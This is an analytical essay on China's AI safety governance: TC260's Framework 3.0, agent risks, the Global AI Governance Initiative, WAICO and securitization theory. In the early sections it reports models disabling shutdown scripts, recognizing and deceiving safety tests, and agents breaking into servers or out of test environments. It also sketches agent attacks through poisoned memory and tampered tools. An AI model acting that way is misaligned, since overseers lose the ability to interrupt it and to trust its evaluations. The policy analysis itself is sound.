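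The committee concludes that such behavior makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests less reliable. Unreliable tests affect the rest of the Framework, because nobody can grade a system properly without knowing what it can do. In CNR's report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Research describes a system in which companies assess their own products, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. If a model can recognize a test, all three checks could produce the same wrong result. China's testing also has more basic gaps. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's support centre, told CNR that regular professional testing is still needed for poisoned data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

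The framework lists autonomous cyberattacks under application risks. TC260 is concerned that AI lets unskilled criminals carry out complex attacks and that defences based on fixed rules will fail. It treats attacks that no person intended as a separate danger. An agent pursuing a legitimate goal may exceed its limits, form its own plan to attack a system and carry it out, which in serious cases could cause widespread damage without warning.

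For example, an engineer might tell the power company's agent to restore a missing data stream that sits on a contractor's server the agent has no permission to enter. An agent with weak restraints might treat the contractor's password system as one more obstacle and break in. TC260 similarly explains that once an agent can use a network, run programs and change files, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real actions. The committee adds that in research and testing, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and broken through the limits of test environments.

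TC260's entry differs from the warning that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the day before version 3.0 came out. The Straits Times reports that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Chen was worried about foreign models, while TC260's entry would apply equally to a Chinese agent working for a Chinese company.

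Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In the preface, TC260 describes this as a trend that has already appeared. It also asks whether the technology's speed and direction could move beyond what people can foresee and control, which is a striking admission from a Chinese standards body. It says the question needs "attention and vigilance", but does not pair that statement with a countermeasure.

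In one clause of its chapter on principles, TC260 proposes to "actively study" norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks on which there is a consensus. The same sentence makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". TC260 doesn't say there who would have to agree or what would count as a catastrophe. It lists threats to human survival, national security and the public interest among the dangers that call for prompt action. It also states that AI must always remain under human control, and calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure this. Xi had asked for much the same measures in April 2025.

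Together, these passages place loss of control in all three risk classes. A model disabling its shutdown script is an inherent risk, an agent breaking into a server is an application risk, and AI escaping human control altogether is a derivative risk. This classification gives engineers smaller failures they can test for now. But it could also lead officials to treat the failures as unrelated, when the same underlying model might cause all of them.

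### AI agents and the second appendix

Agents take up more of version 3.0 than any other new subject. TC260 gives them their own category in the risk catalogue and their own appendix, a risk management framework of about nine pages. The other two appendices, on grading and on principles for trustworthy AI, total about five pages.

The catalogue shows what a company has to manage. For the power company's agent, the four kinds of risk would look like this:

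- Identity and permissions: a thief steals the agent's login, or the company gives it access to more substations than it needs.
- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands an instruction to "reduce load" and cuts off a district.
- Use of tools: an attacker tampers with a weather service that the agent consults, and the agent prepares for a storm that isn't coming.
- Memory: someone plants a false maintenance record, and the agent relies on it for months.

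Each of these needs a different defence, and a company that tested only the underlying language model would miss most of them. Stolen logins and tampered services are familiar security problems, while misunderstood instructions are closer to accidents. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, which suits this subject because a planted record and a misunderstood instruction can cause the same blackout.

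Wen sees a structural change in how cyberspace and the physical world affect each other. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a fuller text of the interview, Wen explains that people used to carry their behavior from the physical world into cyberspace, but an agent's actions in cyberspace can now affect the physical world. Unlike a chatbot, which needs a person to act on its wrong answer, an agent can act on its own mistake before anyone has read it.

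### Export controls on the same list

The inherent class also includes supply-chain risks. TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development and maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain. It warns of a serious risk that supplies of chips, software, tools and services will be cut off as a result. The English edition puts this in a chapter headed "Inherent safety risks of AI", though Western research on AI safety does not usually cover American trade policy.

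Including supply risks makes sense from an engineering standpoint. If the power company depends on a foreign supplier that stops sending security updates, its agent becomes more dangerous. Security engineers routinely plan for the loss of a supplier, and the neighboring entries on faulty chips and software back doors are ordinary technical concerns.

But TC260 is concerned with more than reliability. It complains of barriers to development and attributes malice to other governments, so part of the harm it describes is that China may not be able to build the AI it wants. This follows from the holistic doctrine, which treats failure to develop as a form of insecurity. "AI safety" in the Framework therefore covers the risk of having too little AI as well as the risk of AI going wrong.

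The remedies for these two dangers can conflict. The power company's engineers might want six more months to test whether the agent will obey a shutdown command, while its managers want to replace a foreign model with a Chinese one immediately, before a new export control takes effect. Both could cite the Framework and say they are acting for safety. Grading the risk wouldn't settle the argument, because the grading criteria of setting, intelligence and scale describe an AI system and can't easily measure what a foreign government might do.

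The framework also mixes illegal content with technical safety. TC260 warns that an attacker can get a model to bypass its safeguards and produce illegal information, and that bad training data can harm a model's "value alignment" with the same result. In China, illegal information includes political speech that the Party forbids. The committee also uses "alignment" for the technical problem of getting a model to absorb safety rules during training. A company that reports good alignment results might therefore have taught its model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, questions about Tiananmen Square, or both.

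Some Chinese experts see the framework's breadth as a strength. A researcher named Wang told China Daily that version 2.0 went beyond harmful content to cover social structures, scientific activity and the long-term survival of humanity. Wang said its higher aim was to protect national security, social stability and the continuity of humankind. This groups the three aims together, as the holistic national security concept does.

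The Framework's mixture of risks supports part of Alex Colville's argument that Chinese and Western speakers can share the vocabulary of AI safety without sharing priorities. If a company says it follows the Framework, that reveals little about frontier risk unless one knows which entries it has tested, so asking about particular tests is more useful than relying on the label. The entries on frontier risk may still be sincere. Political control does not explain why TC260 would describe models that disable shutdown scripts, and a complaint about chips elsewhere in the chapter does not make that description less accurate.

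### What changed between the versions

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 diplomatic proposal. Later versions of the framework have kept the same general plan. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, identifies finer risk classes and grading as the main changes in 2025.

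| | 1.0 (9 September 2024) | 2.0 (15 September 2025) | 3.0 (14 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Inherent and application risks | Derivative risks, grading, open models and knowledge of weapons | Agents, embodied AI and matching measures to grades |
| Loss of control | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Reports of models resisting shutdown, deceiving evaluators and breaking out of tests |
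| Example of a new element | The basic list of risks and countermeasures | Principles for trustworthy AI | A risk management framework for agents |

The changes follow events in the industry fairly closely. Version 2.0 came after Chinese developers had released many open models, and version 3.0 came after agents had spread and begun to misbehave in tests. Because the Framework can be revised faster than a law, it is a better guide to what Chinese specialists currently worry about. However, an entry in one version doesn't show that officials have acted on it.

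### Who the Framework is for

A month after version 2.0 was released, Sheehan and Singer asked whether TC260 was mainly addressing foreigners or Chinese officials and companies. The passages on loss of control might be diplomacy if the main audience was foreign, but they would be better evidence of what Chinese specialists believe and which rules might follow if it was domestic.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is mainly a plan for Chinese regulators and standards bodies, and secondarily an example for other countries. They point out that version 1.0 had led to Chinese standards. TC260 also released version 2.0 during China's national cybersecurity week, a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away. At the UN, China presented a different proposal, on spreading the use of AI. Some evidence does suggest that the Framework was also meant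 for readers abroad. TC260 tied it to the Global AI Governance Initiative, published the first two versions in English, and called for countries to share information about AI threats.

Thorbecke, by contrast, takes version 3.0's publication in English as a clear sign that Beijing was aiming at Western audiences. This is weak evidence, since the earlier versions also had English editions. TC260 again released the framework during the cybersecurity week, this time in Jinan, and much of the text is practical advice for companies and users. Sheehan and Singer's reading still seems better, though the clause on catastrophic risk does need a foreign audience, because China can't reach an international consensus alone.

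Sheehan and Singer also compare the Framework with the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. Both are voluntary guides that could lead to standards or regulation, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guide into binding standards and other regulatory tools much faster. They think the Party prefers to use standards and testing to control AI without heavy new regulation, and note that China's testing for frontier risk was behind US testing.

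They find that China gives more weight to the opportunities of development than to the risks "in both rhetoric and practice". The main purpose of binding AI rules up to then had been to control political content, and they did not expect that to change. But they think the technical detail in version 2.0 might give some substance to talk about safety that had been largely symbolic. They quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes in that version.

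Version 3.0 fits this assessment. It describes dangerous behavior more concretely, but its first priority is still to promote AI. The committee kept that priority even after a summer of alarming incidents.

### The standards that followed

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Standards for labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect, and Sheehan and Singer cite them as evidence that the Framework leads to real rules. But the Framework seems to have incorporated labelling work that was already under way. A list of Chinese AI rules by the law firm HSF Kramer includes a TC260 guide to labelling such content from August 2023, more than a year before version 1.0.

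The link between the Framework and a formal standard is clearer for grading. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a standard for classifying and grading AI risks. Such a standard could specify whether a highly capable model should receive a high risk grade before anyone deploys it, which the laboratory example leaves open.

Agents have received the most attention since then. On 8 May 2026, the internet regulator, the economic planning ministry and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first to treat agents as a subject of regulation in their own right. The Straits Times reports that the policy directs developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and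 gives users the final say over an agent's decisions. On 1 July, TC260 added a practice guideline for people and organizations that use agents. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from a trade group for American technology companies, explains that the guideline covers the whole period from assessing an agent to taking it out of service.

These documents bring the Framework closer to everyday practice, but they mostly address how products behave in use. The May policy calls for better safety capabilities, which is easier to satisfy than a requirement that models pass a test. A developer could improve its tools for blocking a misbehaving agent without ever testing whether its newest model can help make a biological weapon or copy itself to another server.

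The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law creates no detailed duties for companies, but it gives regulators a basis for writing some later, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The legislature has put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft of a comprehensive law. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed an unofficial model law with licences for high-risk AI.

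China therefore appears to have no binding rule requiring developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities and withhold any that fail. The rules with the most force still concern content, registration and labelling. A committee close to their regulator has given developers a detailed description of frontier risks, but they remain largely free to decide how to respond.

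## The Global AI Governance Initiative and the idea of common security

China presented its position on AI to other governments almost a year before TC260 published the first version of its framework. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a summit for countries in the Belt and Road overseas infrastructure program. China's UN ambassador forwarded the text to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The Initiative is not binding, even on China. It matters mainly because Chinese diplomats have since built on it with a UN resolution, an action plan and, in 2026, an international organization based in Shanghai.

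### The eleven proposals

In the preamble of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China asks all countries to give equal emphasis to development and security. It also asks them to commit to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". Eleven proposals follow:

1. Develop AI to increase human wellbeing, on condition that society stays secure and developers respect people's rights and interests.
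2. Respect other countries' sovereignty and laws when supplying them with AI, and do not use it to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in their affairs.
3. Stop terrorists and organized criminals from misusing AI, and act prudently with military AI, especially if you are a major power.
4. Give every country an equal right to develop and use AI, share the technology on open-source terms, and do not obstruct others through ideological blocs, technological monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures".
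5. Test and manage AI according to its level of risk, and keep it under human control.
6. Write laws that protect privacy and data.
7. Avoid discrimination in data, algorithms and products.
8. Put ethics first, with review systems and clear lines of responsibility.
9. Make decisions by consensus, gradually, and with respect for differences between countries' policies.
10. Use AI itself to prevent AI risks.
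11. Give developing countries a greater voice, and support discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

The fifth proposal comes closest to addressing frontier risk. The ministry wants research and development organizations to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". TC260 later developed the proposal's idea of risk levels into its grading scheme. But the ministry does not say what level of risk should stop a release, or who would check a developer's tests.

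The fourth proposal is obviously aimed at the United States, although the ministry names no country. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and it tightened the restrictions on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's announcement. TC260 repeated the complaint about monopolies and supply chains in the Framework, which treats these problems as a safety risk.

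The principle of equal emphasis on development and security comes from China's domestic doctrine. Abroad, it also works as a promise to governments with few data centers and no large AI companies that other countries won't use safety rules to keep them out of the industry. But it gives no guidance on which should come first when a safety measure would slow development, which is when governments most need that guidance.

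### Two ideas of security in one text

The four adjectives in the preamble come from the Global Security Initiative, which Xi proposed to other governments in April 2022. China Daily reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson described the AI initiative as part of the effort to advance the security initiative. In *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, the Chinese government sought international mechanisms and standards for AI security that many countries would help write.

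The holistic concept sets out what Chinese officials must protect at home and abroad, and puts Party rule first. Common security, by contrast, is a principle for relations between states, under which none should seek its own security at another's expense. Chinese officials can lose their jobs for neglecting the holistic concept, but states face no penalty for ignoring common security, because China has offered the principle to other governments without any means of enforcing it.

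The AI initiative combines the two more closely than the English text suggests. The "social security" in its first proposal translates *shehui anquan*, which means the security of society, not pensions, and is one of the eleven domains Xi listed in 2014. The second proposal protects each country's "social systems and social order" from outside interference. In effect, it offers every government what the Party, at home, calls political security. China promises not to use AI to undermine other governments and expects the same promise in return.

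That bargain works as long as "security" means the security of governments, but it offers much less to people who need protection from their own government. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes this objection in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Slovak research institute CEIAS. He argues that China's model of digital sovereignty is in practice not constrained by international human rights law. The Initiative does include privacy, fairness and respect for rights, but its ninth proposal also requires countries to respect each other's differences in policy, so each government can decide what those principles require.

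The two ideas can also be at odds when China's interests conflict with a neighbor's. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists published by the Stanford project DigiChina, DigiChina editor Johanna Costigan gives Taiwan as an example. Taiwan is building a language model from its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this, even though it often calls for respecting other cultures. Beijing would answer that common security applies between states and that Taiwan isn't one. This answer is consistent, but it lets China decide who benefits from the principle.

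### From a UN resolution to an organization in Shanghai

China's first success with the Initiative was a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI. The Assembly adopted it by consensus. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes the resolution as connecting AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also chair a group of countries and UN bodies that holds seminars on AI capacity building. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, and capacity building is the part of the Initiative that is easiest for other governments to support.

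On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by calling AI an international public good. Basu counts thirteen points in the plan, which cover safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and notes that it treats the UN as the "main channel" for governance. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organization but gave few details about how it would work.

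A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. They included China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan. Eight more countries signed within weeks, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which lists sixteen members in Asia (counting Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. No Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the original signatories, as the magazine India's World points out.

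WAICO also differs from what China suggested in the 2023 Initiative, which supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an institution to govern AI. Caixin Global (2026) reports that WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system. Its members promise to follow the UN Charter and promote the UN's work on AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres calls WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. His attendance and comment give WAICO some legitimacy but don't make it answerable to the General Assembly.

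### What WAICO can do about safety

WAICO has no stated power to make anyone's AI safer. Article 2 of its agreement lists four purposes, according to a commentary by the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras on an international law blog (Magliveras, 2026). One is for members to address AI risks together and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. The other three concern access to the technology, fair conditions for developing it and the gap between rich and poor countries.

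Under Article 3, WAICO is to pursue these purposes by matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, helping with training, encouraging open-source development and cooperating with other international bodies. The function most relevant to safety is to "align and coordinate" members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards and to share good practice. None of the functions Magliveras lists would let WAICO inspect a laboratory, require a test or stop the release of a model. Article 3 also limits the organization to civilian AI, so it has no role in the military uses that the 2023 Initiative asked major powers to treat with care.

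Suppose a Chinese company found in its own tests that a model it had trained resisted shutdown. WAICO's Council, made up of the member states, could discuss the case if someone reported it. It could also recommend a common test, which members could write into their own law. But the functions in the agreement would not require the company to report the result, nor would they give WAICO's staff a right to see the model.

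A contributor to the international law site Völkerrechtsblog used China's 2025 proposal as the starting point for a stronger design, a treaty body partly inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would have had authority to harmonize safety standards and monitor members' compliance. The governments that signed in Shanghai instead chose coordination, which more states can accept because it requires less of them.

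Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could one day produce binding principles without a new treaty, and that UN bodies would then find them hard to ignore when drafting their own rules. The Council decides by consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, so the agreement gives China no formal veto. Funding could matter more than voting rules, because companies and individuals may contribute to the budget if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. AI developers could therefore help pay for the organization that coordinates standards for their products.

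Most of this remains hypothetical because the agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. China ratified it on 6 November 2026, when the National People's Congress Standing Committee approved it. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that the organization had 38 founding members, and he described it as still in preparation.

WAICO's membership also limits what it can do. The United States has not joined, which leaves out the leading American AI companies, and SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities. If WAICO did agree on a strict standard for frontier models, it would mainly affect Chinese developers.

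### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

The day after the signing, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), he asks how people should get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance should respond to the ethical problems technology creates, and how everyone can benefit from AI when the gap between countries keeps widening.

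Xi's answers are mostly about development and fairness. He praises open-source AI, says that AI should not erode the world's cultures, and wants governments to coordinate their rules and standards through "true multilateralism". He also says that over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, set up cooperation centers with six regional groupings, and enable thirty countries to use an AI-powered weather warning system. None of these offers involves testing AI models for dangerous behavior.

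The second of Xi's four recommendations is about risk. He asks for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control", as he had asked the Politburo in 2025. Near the end he goes further, saying that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in the DigiChina forum, identifies this as Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. He had raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. The AI-specific mention is much better evidence than the ambiguous word "controllable".

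Arcesati still cautions that the speech doesn't make clear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. An essay published a day earlier in the Party's leading theory journal used human control in a wider sense that included preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. Someone could favor control in that sense because people are becoming too dependent on chatbots, without having considered that a model might disable its own shutdown script.

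Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, sees a change in emphasis. Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety for the end of a speech or mention it in a catch-all sentence. Lu suggests that they treated the dangers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most AI products) as remote while Chinese models were behind, and took those dangers more seriously as the gap closed. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits a commercial motive, since a country that wants to sell advanced AI abroad has to reassure its customers. Lu leaves open whether action will follow and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models.

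### The charge of overstretching national security

Right after the call for human control, Xi asks countries to reject the "overstretching" of national security in AI and the ranking of one state's security above another's. Overstretching (*anquan fanhua*) is Beijing's term for using national security as a pretext, and Chinese officials use it mainly to criticize American technology controls.

An obvious objection to Xi's complaint that too many things are called national security is that China has stretched the concept further than almost any other country. Its own doctrine covers twenty domains, including food and the deep sea.

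The second half of Xi's sentence suggests a better defense: a government may define its own security as broadly as it likes if it does not protect itself at other states' expense. Xi does not spell out this argument, but it follows from the principle of common security. Adding AI to China's list of security domains puts more rules on Chinese companies but does not stop a hospital in Nairobi from buying any computer it wants, whereas American chip export controls limit what people in other countries can build. On this view, the holistic concept is a form of self-protection, while the American controls are coercion.

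This distinction answers the simplest charge of hypocrisy. It is less helpful for judging a particular measure, because governments on both sides say they are protecting themselves. American officials defend the chip controls by saying that China's armed forces would use the chips. They could add that a country that refuses to sell its own products is only deciding what to do with its own property. A fairer test would be whether a measure mainly governs the state's own territory and trade or also tries to control dealings between other countries.

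Some American chip rules fail that test because they cover foreign-made products that rely on American technology. Rules that China's Ministry of Commerce announced in October 2025, citing national security, failed it too. Companies abroad would have needed the ministry's permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths, a group of metals vital to electronics, made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The ministry planned to review applications case by case if the materials were for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. China suspended the rules for a year that November, during a trade truce with Washington. China could fairly call the rules a response to American pressure, but they would also have bound companies in countries that had no part in the dispute.

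Chinese AI products are a less clear case. Basu warns that a language model from a Chinese company might censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever people use it. The answers Alex Colville got when he asked Chinese chatbots about Uyghur culture suggest that this already happens. Nobody has to use a Chinese model, and developers abroad can retrain an open one, so "coercion" is too strong a word. But if a user in Jakarta unknowingly receives the Party's account of Xinjiang, the model is influencing that user in a way that the Initiative's second proposal was supposed to rule out.

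Arcesati mentions media reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open-source models, and says it is unclear whether the reason is safety or fear of losing know-how. If Beijing does restrict them, it will have to explain why withholding a dangerous model is legitimate self-protection, after years of describing American technology controls as a way to hold others back. It could reasonably argue that a model that helps people make biological weapons endangers every country, including the one that releases it. But the United States could use the same argument to justify some of its own restrictions, and the dispute would then have to be about evidence of danger instead of who is overstretching the concept of national security.

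So Beijing's doctrine and its complaint are compatible in principle, but its practice does not consistently meet the standard it sets for others.

### Influence and relief from export controls

Critics doubt that common security is the main purpose of this diplomacy. Basu argues that China wants to rewrite global norms to suit its authoritarian interests, and expects it to use WAICO to agree on positions with friendly states before raising them at the UN. Caster thinks WAICO can succeed without replacing existing bodies, by training officials, setting standards and building networks until China's approach looks like normal international practice.

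WAICO also has a commercial side. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes it as a way to draw developing countries toward Chinese AI products while cheap, open American alternatives are scarce. Its function of matching supply with demand would help, because China is likely to be the largest supplier among the members. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, sees a similar strategy in Xi's praise for open-source AI. Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and run, and these could become the default in countries where cost matters more than small gains in performance. García Herrero adds that this has produced very little profit, since companies can hardly charge a premium for models they give away.

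The Initiative's attack on monopolies and coercive measures shows a wish for relief from export controls. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes an analysis by a Chinese research institute that contrasts an open, inclusive path led by China with an American one based on export controls and exclusive groups. However, WAICO can't lift American export controls, and the United States is not a member. Any direct gain for China would be political, from making the controls look harmful to the developing world and not only to Chinese companies.

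China's defenders can reasonably reply that many countries do risk being left out of an economy built on AI. Costigan points out that offers to protect them are probably more persuasive in places without frontier AI companies, which is most of the world. Guterres similarly said in Shanghai that governing the technology could not be left to a handful of countries or companies. China is also not the only country to seek influence. Basu acknowledges that the United States shaped the rules of the internet to reflect its values and benefit its companies.

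In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not endorsed China's diplomatic push or backed its new institutions, and predicted that they would keep dealing with China, Europe and the United States at once. Dozens of them have since signed the WAICO agreement. The prediction may still hold, because signing commits a government to little before ratification and a member can leave with a year's notice.

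In the CEIAS collection, CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová suggests that WAICO so far looks more like an umbrella for training programs and projects that China already runs with individual countries. Critics who see it chiefly as a body for setting norms may therefore be wrong. Norms may instead spread through Chinese products, as governments and companies build services on Chinese models and adopt the safety practices that come with them.

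The quality of those practices would then matter well beyond China. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behavior than comparable Western ones, and thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged more rigorous testing. WAICO's founders authorized it to do so under the heading of standards and good practice. In November, Guo said the organization planned to focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries.

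## What securitization means and whether China has securitized AI

In international relations theory, securitization means presenting an issue to an audience as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable. Writers on Chinese AI policy often use the word more loosely, to mean only that officials talk about AI as a security matter. China includes AI on its official list of security domains, but that does not establish that anyone has securitized it in the stricter sense.

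### The conditions

Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, developed the idea in the late 1980s. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), restates their model and adapts it to China. It has five main conditions:

- A speaker has enough authority to be heard, usually as a political leader or a state body.
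- The speaker names a referent object, the thing said to be in danger, such as a regime, a nation or humanity.
- The speaker claims that something threatens its survival.
- An audience accepts the claim, or at least does not oppose it.
- Measures follow that go beyond the normal rules and that the audience would otherwise have refused to tolerate.

Securitization theory borrows from the philosophy of language. Just as a person makes a promise by saying "I promise", a leader who successfully presents something as a security threat changes what the government is allowed to do about it. This doesn't depend on whether the threat is real, so a government can securitize an imaginary danger or ignore a real one.

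Food, another domain on China's list, illustrates what counts as securitization. Limiting the amount of lead in noodles is ordinary regulation. A minister who calls the grain supply vital to national security while asking for a larger budget has only mentioned security. Food is securitized when a leader announces that saboteurs are about to starve the nation, the public accepts the claim, and soldiers take over the mills.

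Scholars disagree about the last condition. Some require actual measures, while others require only that the audience be willing to support them. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of American speech acts, uses a looser definition, in which the speaker frames AI as a security issue that "justifies exceptional political and regulatory treatment". Requiring actual measures works better for China. Outsiders can often see what the government did, but they can seldom tell whether a Chinese audience has been persuaded, because people who disagree have good reason to keep quiet.

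### Threats to humanity

Buzan and Wæver later added the idea of macrosecuritization, where the thing in danger is larger than a nation or region, such as humanity or civilization. Their four proposed examples were the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. Loss of control over AI would fit naturally as a fifth example.

Global claims of this kind work differently from national ones. Most countries have laws for a national emergency, but there are hardly any for a global one. Remedying a global threat may also require governments to give up some sovereignty, as some opponents of nuclear weapons have demanded. According to Vuori, a state that encounters such a claim can adopt it, try to change it, keep the issue on the agenda as ordinary politics, or try to take it off the agenda.

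China has responded differently to different claims of global threat. It adopted the war on terror in September 2001 and began calling unrest in Xinjiang terrorism, having previously described it as separatism and counter-revolution. Vuori looked for Chinese arguments that nuclear weapons physically threaten humanity and found none, even though China supports abolishing them. Climate change rose high on the political agenda, but Chinese leaders treated it more as a matter of international politics than of national security, which Vuori calls macropoliticization. The climate case shows that a government can talk seriously and often about a global danger without securitizing it.

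### Zeng's study and the 2017 plan

Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, applies the theory to official Chinese statements about AI and argues that the central government is securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness, the regime's concern for its own security and tension between the great powers all make this easier. In this account, the government uses security language more to coordinate a large and scattered country than to suspend the rules.

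China's cabinet issued the central document of that period, the New Generation AI Development Plan, in July 2017. Bartley (2025) recounts in *China's AI Development Trajectory* that the government called AI a "major strategic opportunity", sought a "first-mover advantage" and aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation. It also wanted closer integration of civilian and military work on AI, and told local governments to build up new AI industries and industrial parks. In an interview for Chatham House's *Can China become the AI superpower?*, Zeng describes the plan as primarily a way to mobilize domestic actors. More than twenty cities followed with their own AI policies, including tax cuts to encourage companies to invest.

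The cities' response shows that the plan mobilized people, but it doesn't show that a sense of danger motivated them. Bartley finds that national competitiveness and national security dominated the plan, yet local officials took this as permission to compete with one another. Bartley also cites research showing that local officials put AI's economic potential ahead of Beijing's security goals. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "go-go era" of Chinese AI policy, a label that doesn't suggest an emergency. Tax breaks and industrial parks are standard tools of Chinese industrial policy. The plan therefore had an authoritative speaker and a willing audience, but only a weak claim about survival and no exceptional measures.

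Zeng warned that securitization could turn China inward and damage its AI industry. So far the industry has done better than this warning suggested. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng 2025) describes the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a source of American anxiety. Bartley goes further and takes China's early progress as a sign that securitization is working. However, DeepSeek's success doesn't show that security language caused it, and the industry might have grown faster without the pressure.

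After Zeng's 2021 study, the United States imposed restrictions on advanced chips in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Studies since then have therefore had more threats to examine. Zeng's 2025 article deals with ideological security, while Bartley concentrates on computing power.

### Does the theory fit China?

Some later work uses the term very broadly. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) divides Chinese science policy into three periods and calls the one since 2012 "comprehensive securitization". A label this broad can't distinguish a rule about chatbots from a drive to replace foreign chips. And if the holistic concept makes nearly everything a security matter, then security measures are normal politics in China, and the theory's term "exceptional" may mean nothing.

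The theory's origins add to the problem, because Wæver was writing in Europe near the end of the Cold War, where invoking national security could help a government escape democratic constraints. The Chinese Communist Party has much less need to invoke it for that purpose. Nyman objects that the 1998 model ties security to a military and political understanding drawn from European and American experience, so only certain kinds of statement count as securitization.

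Vuori's first reply is that politicizing everything is different from securitizing everything. A totalitarian state may claim authority over every part of life, but even there "not all politics is about survival", and the state's harshest methods are special measures rather than daily routine. The campaign against the Falun Gong spiritual movement from 1999 and the internment camps in Xinjiang both went far beyond ordinary policing, which shows that exceptional measures exist in China and that outsiders can recognize them. Vuori concedes that the National Security Commission has made security language more routine than it was when leaders used it mainly in campaigns against particular threats.

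The second reply is that security language can have at least five purposes:

- to put an issue on the agenda
- to justify future measures
- to deter an opponent
- to control subordinates
- to justify past actions or keep an existing threat alive

Only some of these purposes involve breaking rules. Zeng's account of mobilization fits the first and fourth purposes much better than it fits the 1998 definition. A city official who hears that AI is a matter of national security will find it harder to ignore Beijing's instructions, even if no rule has changed.

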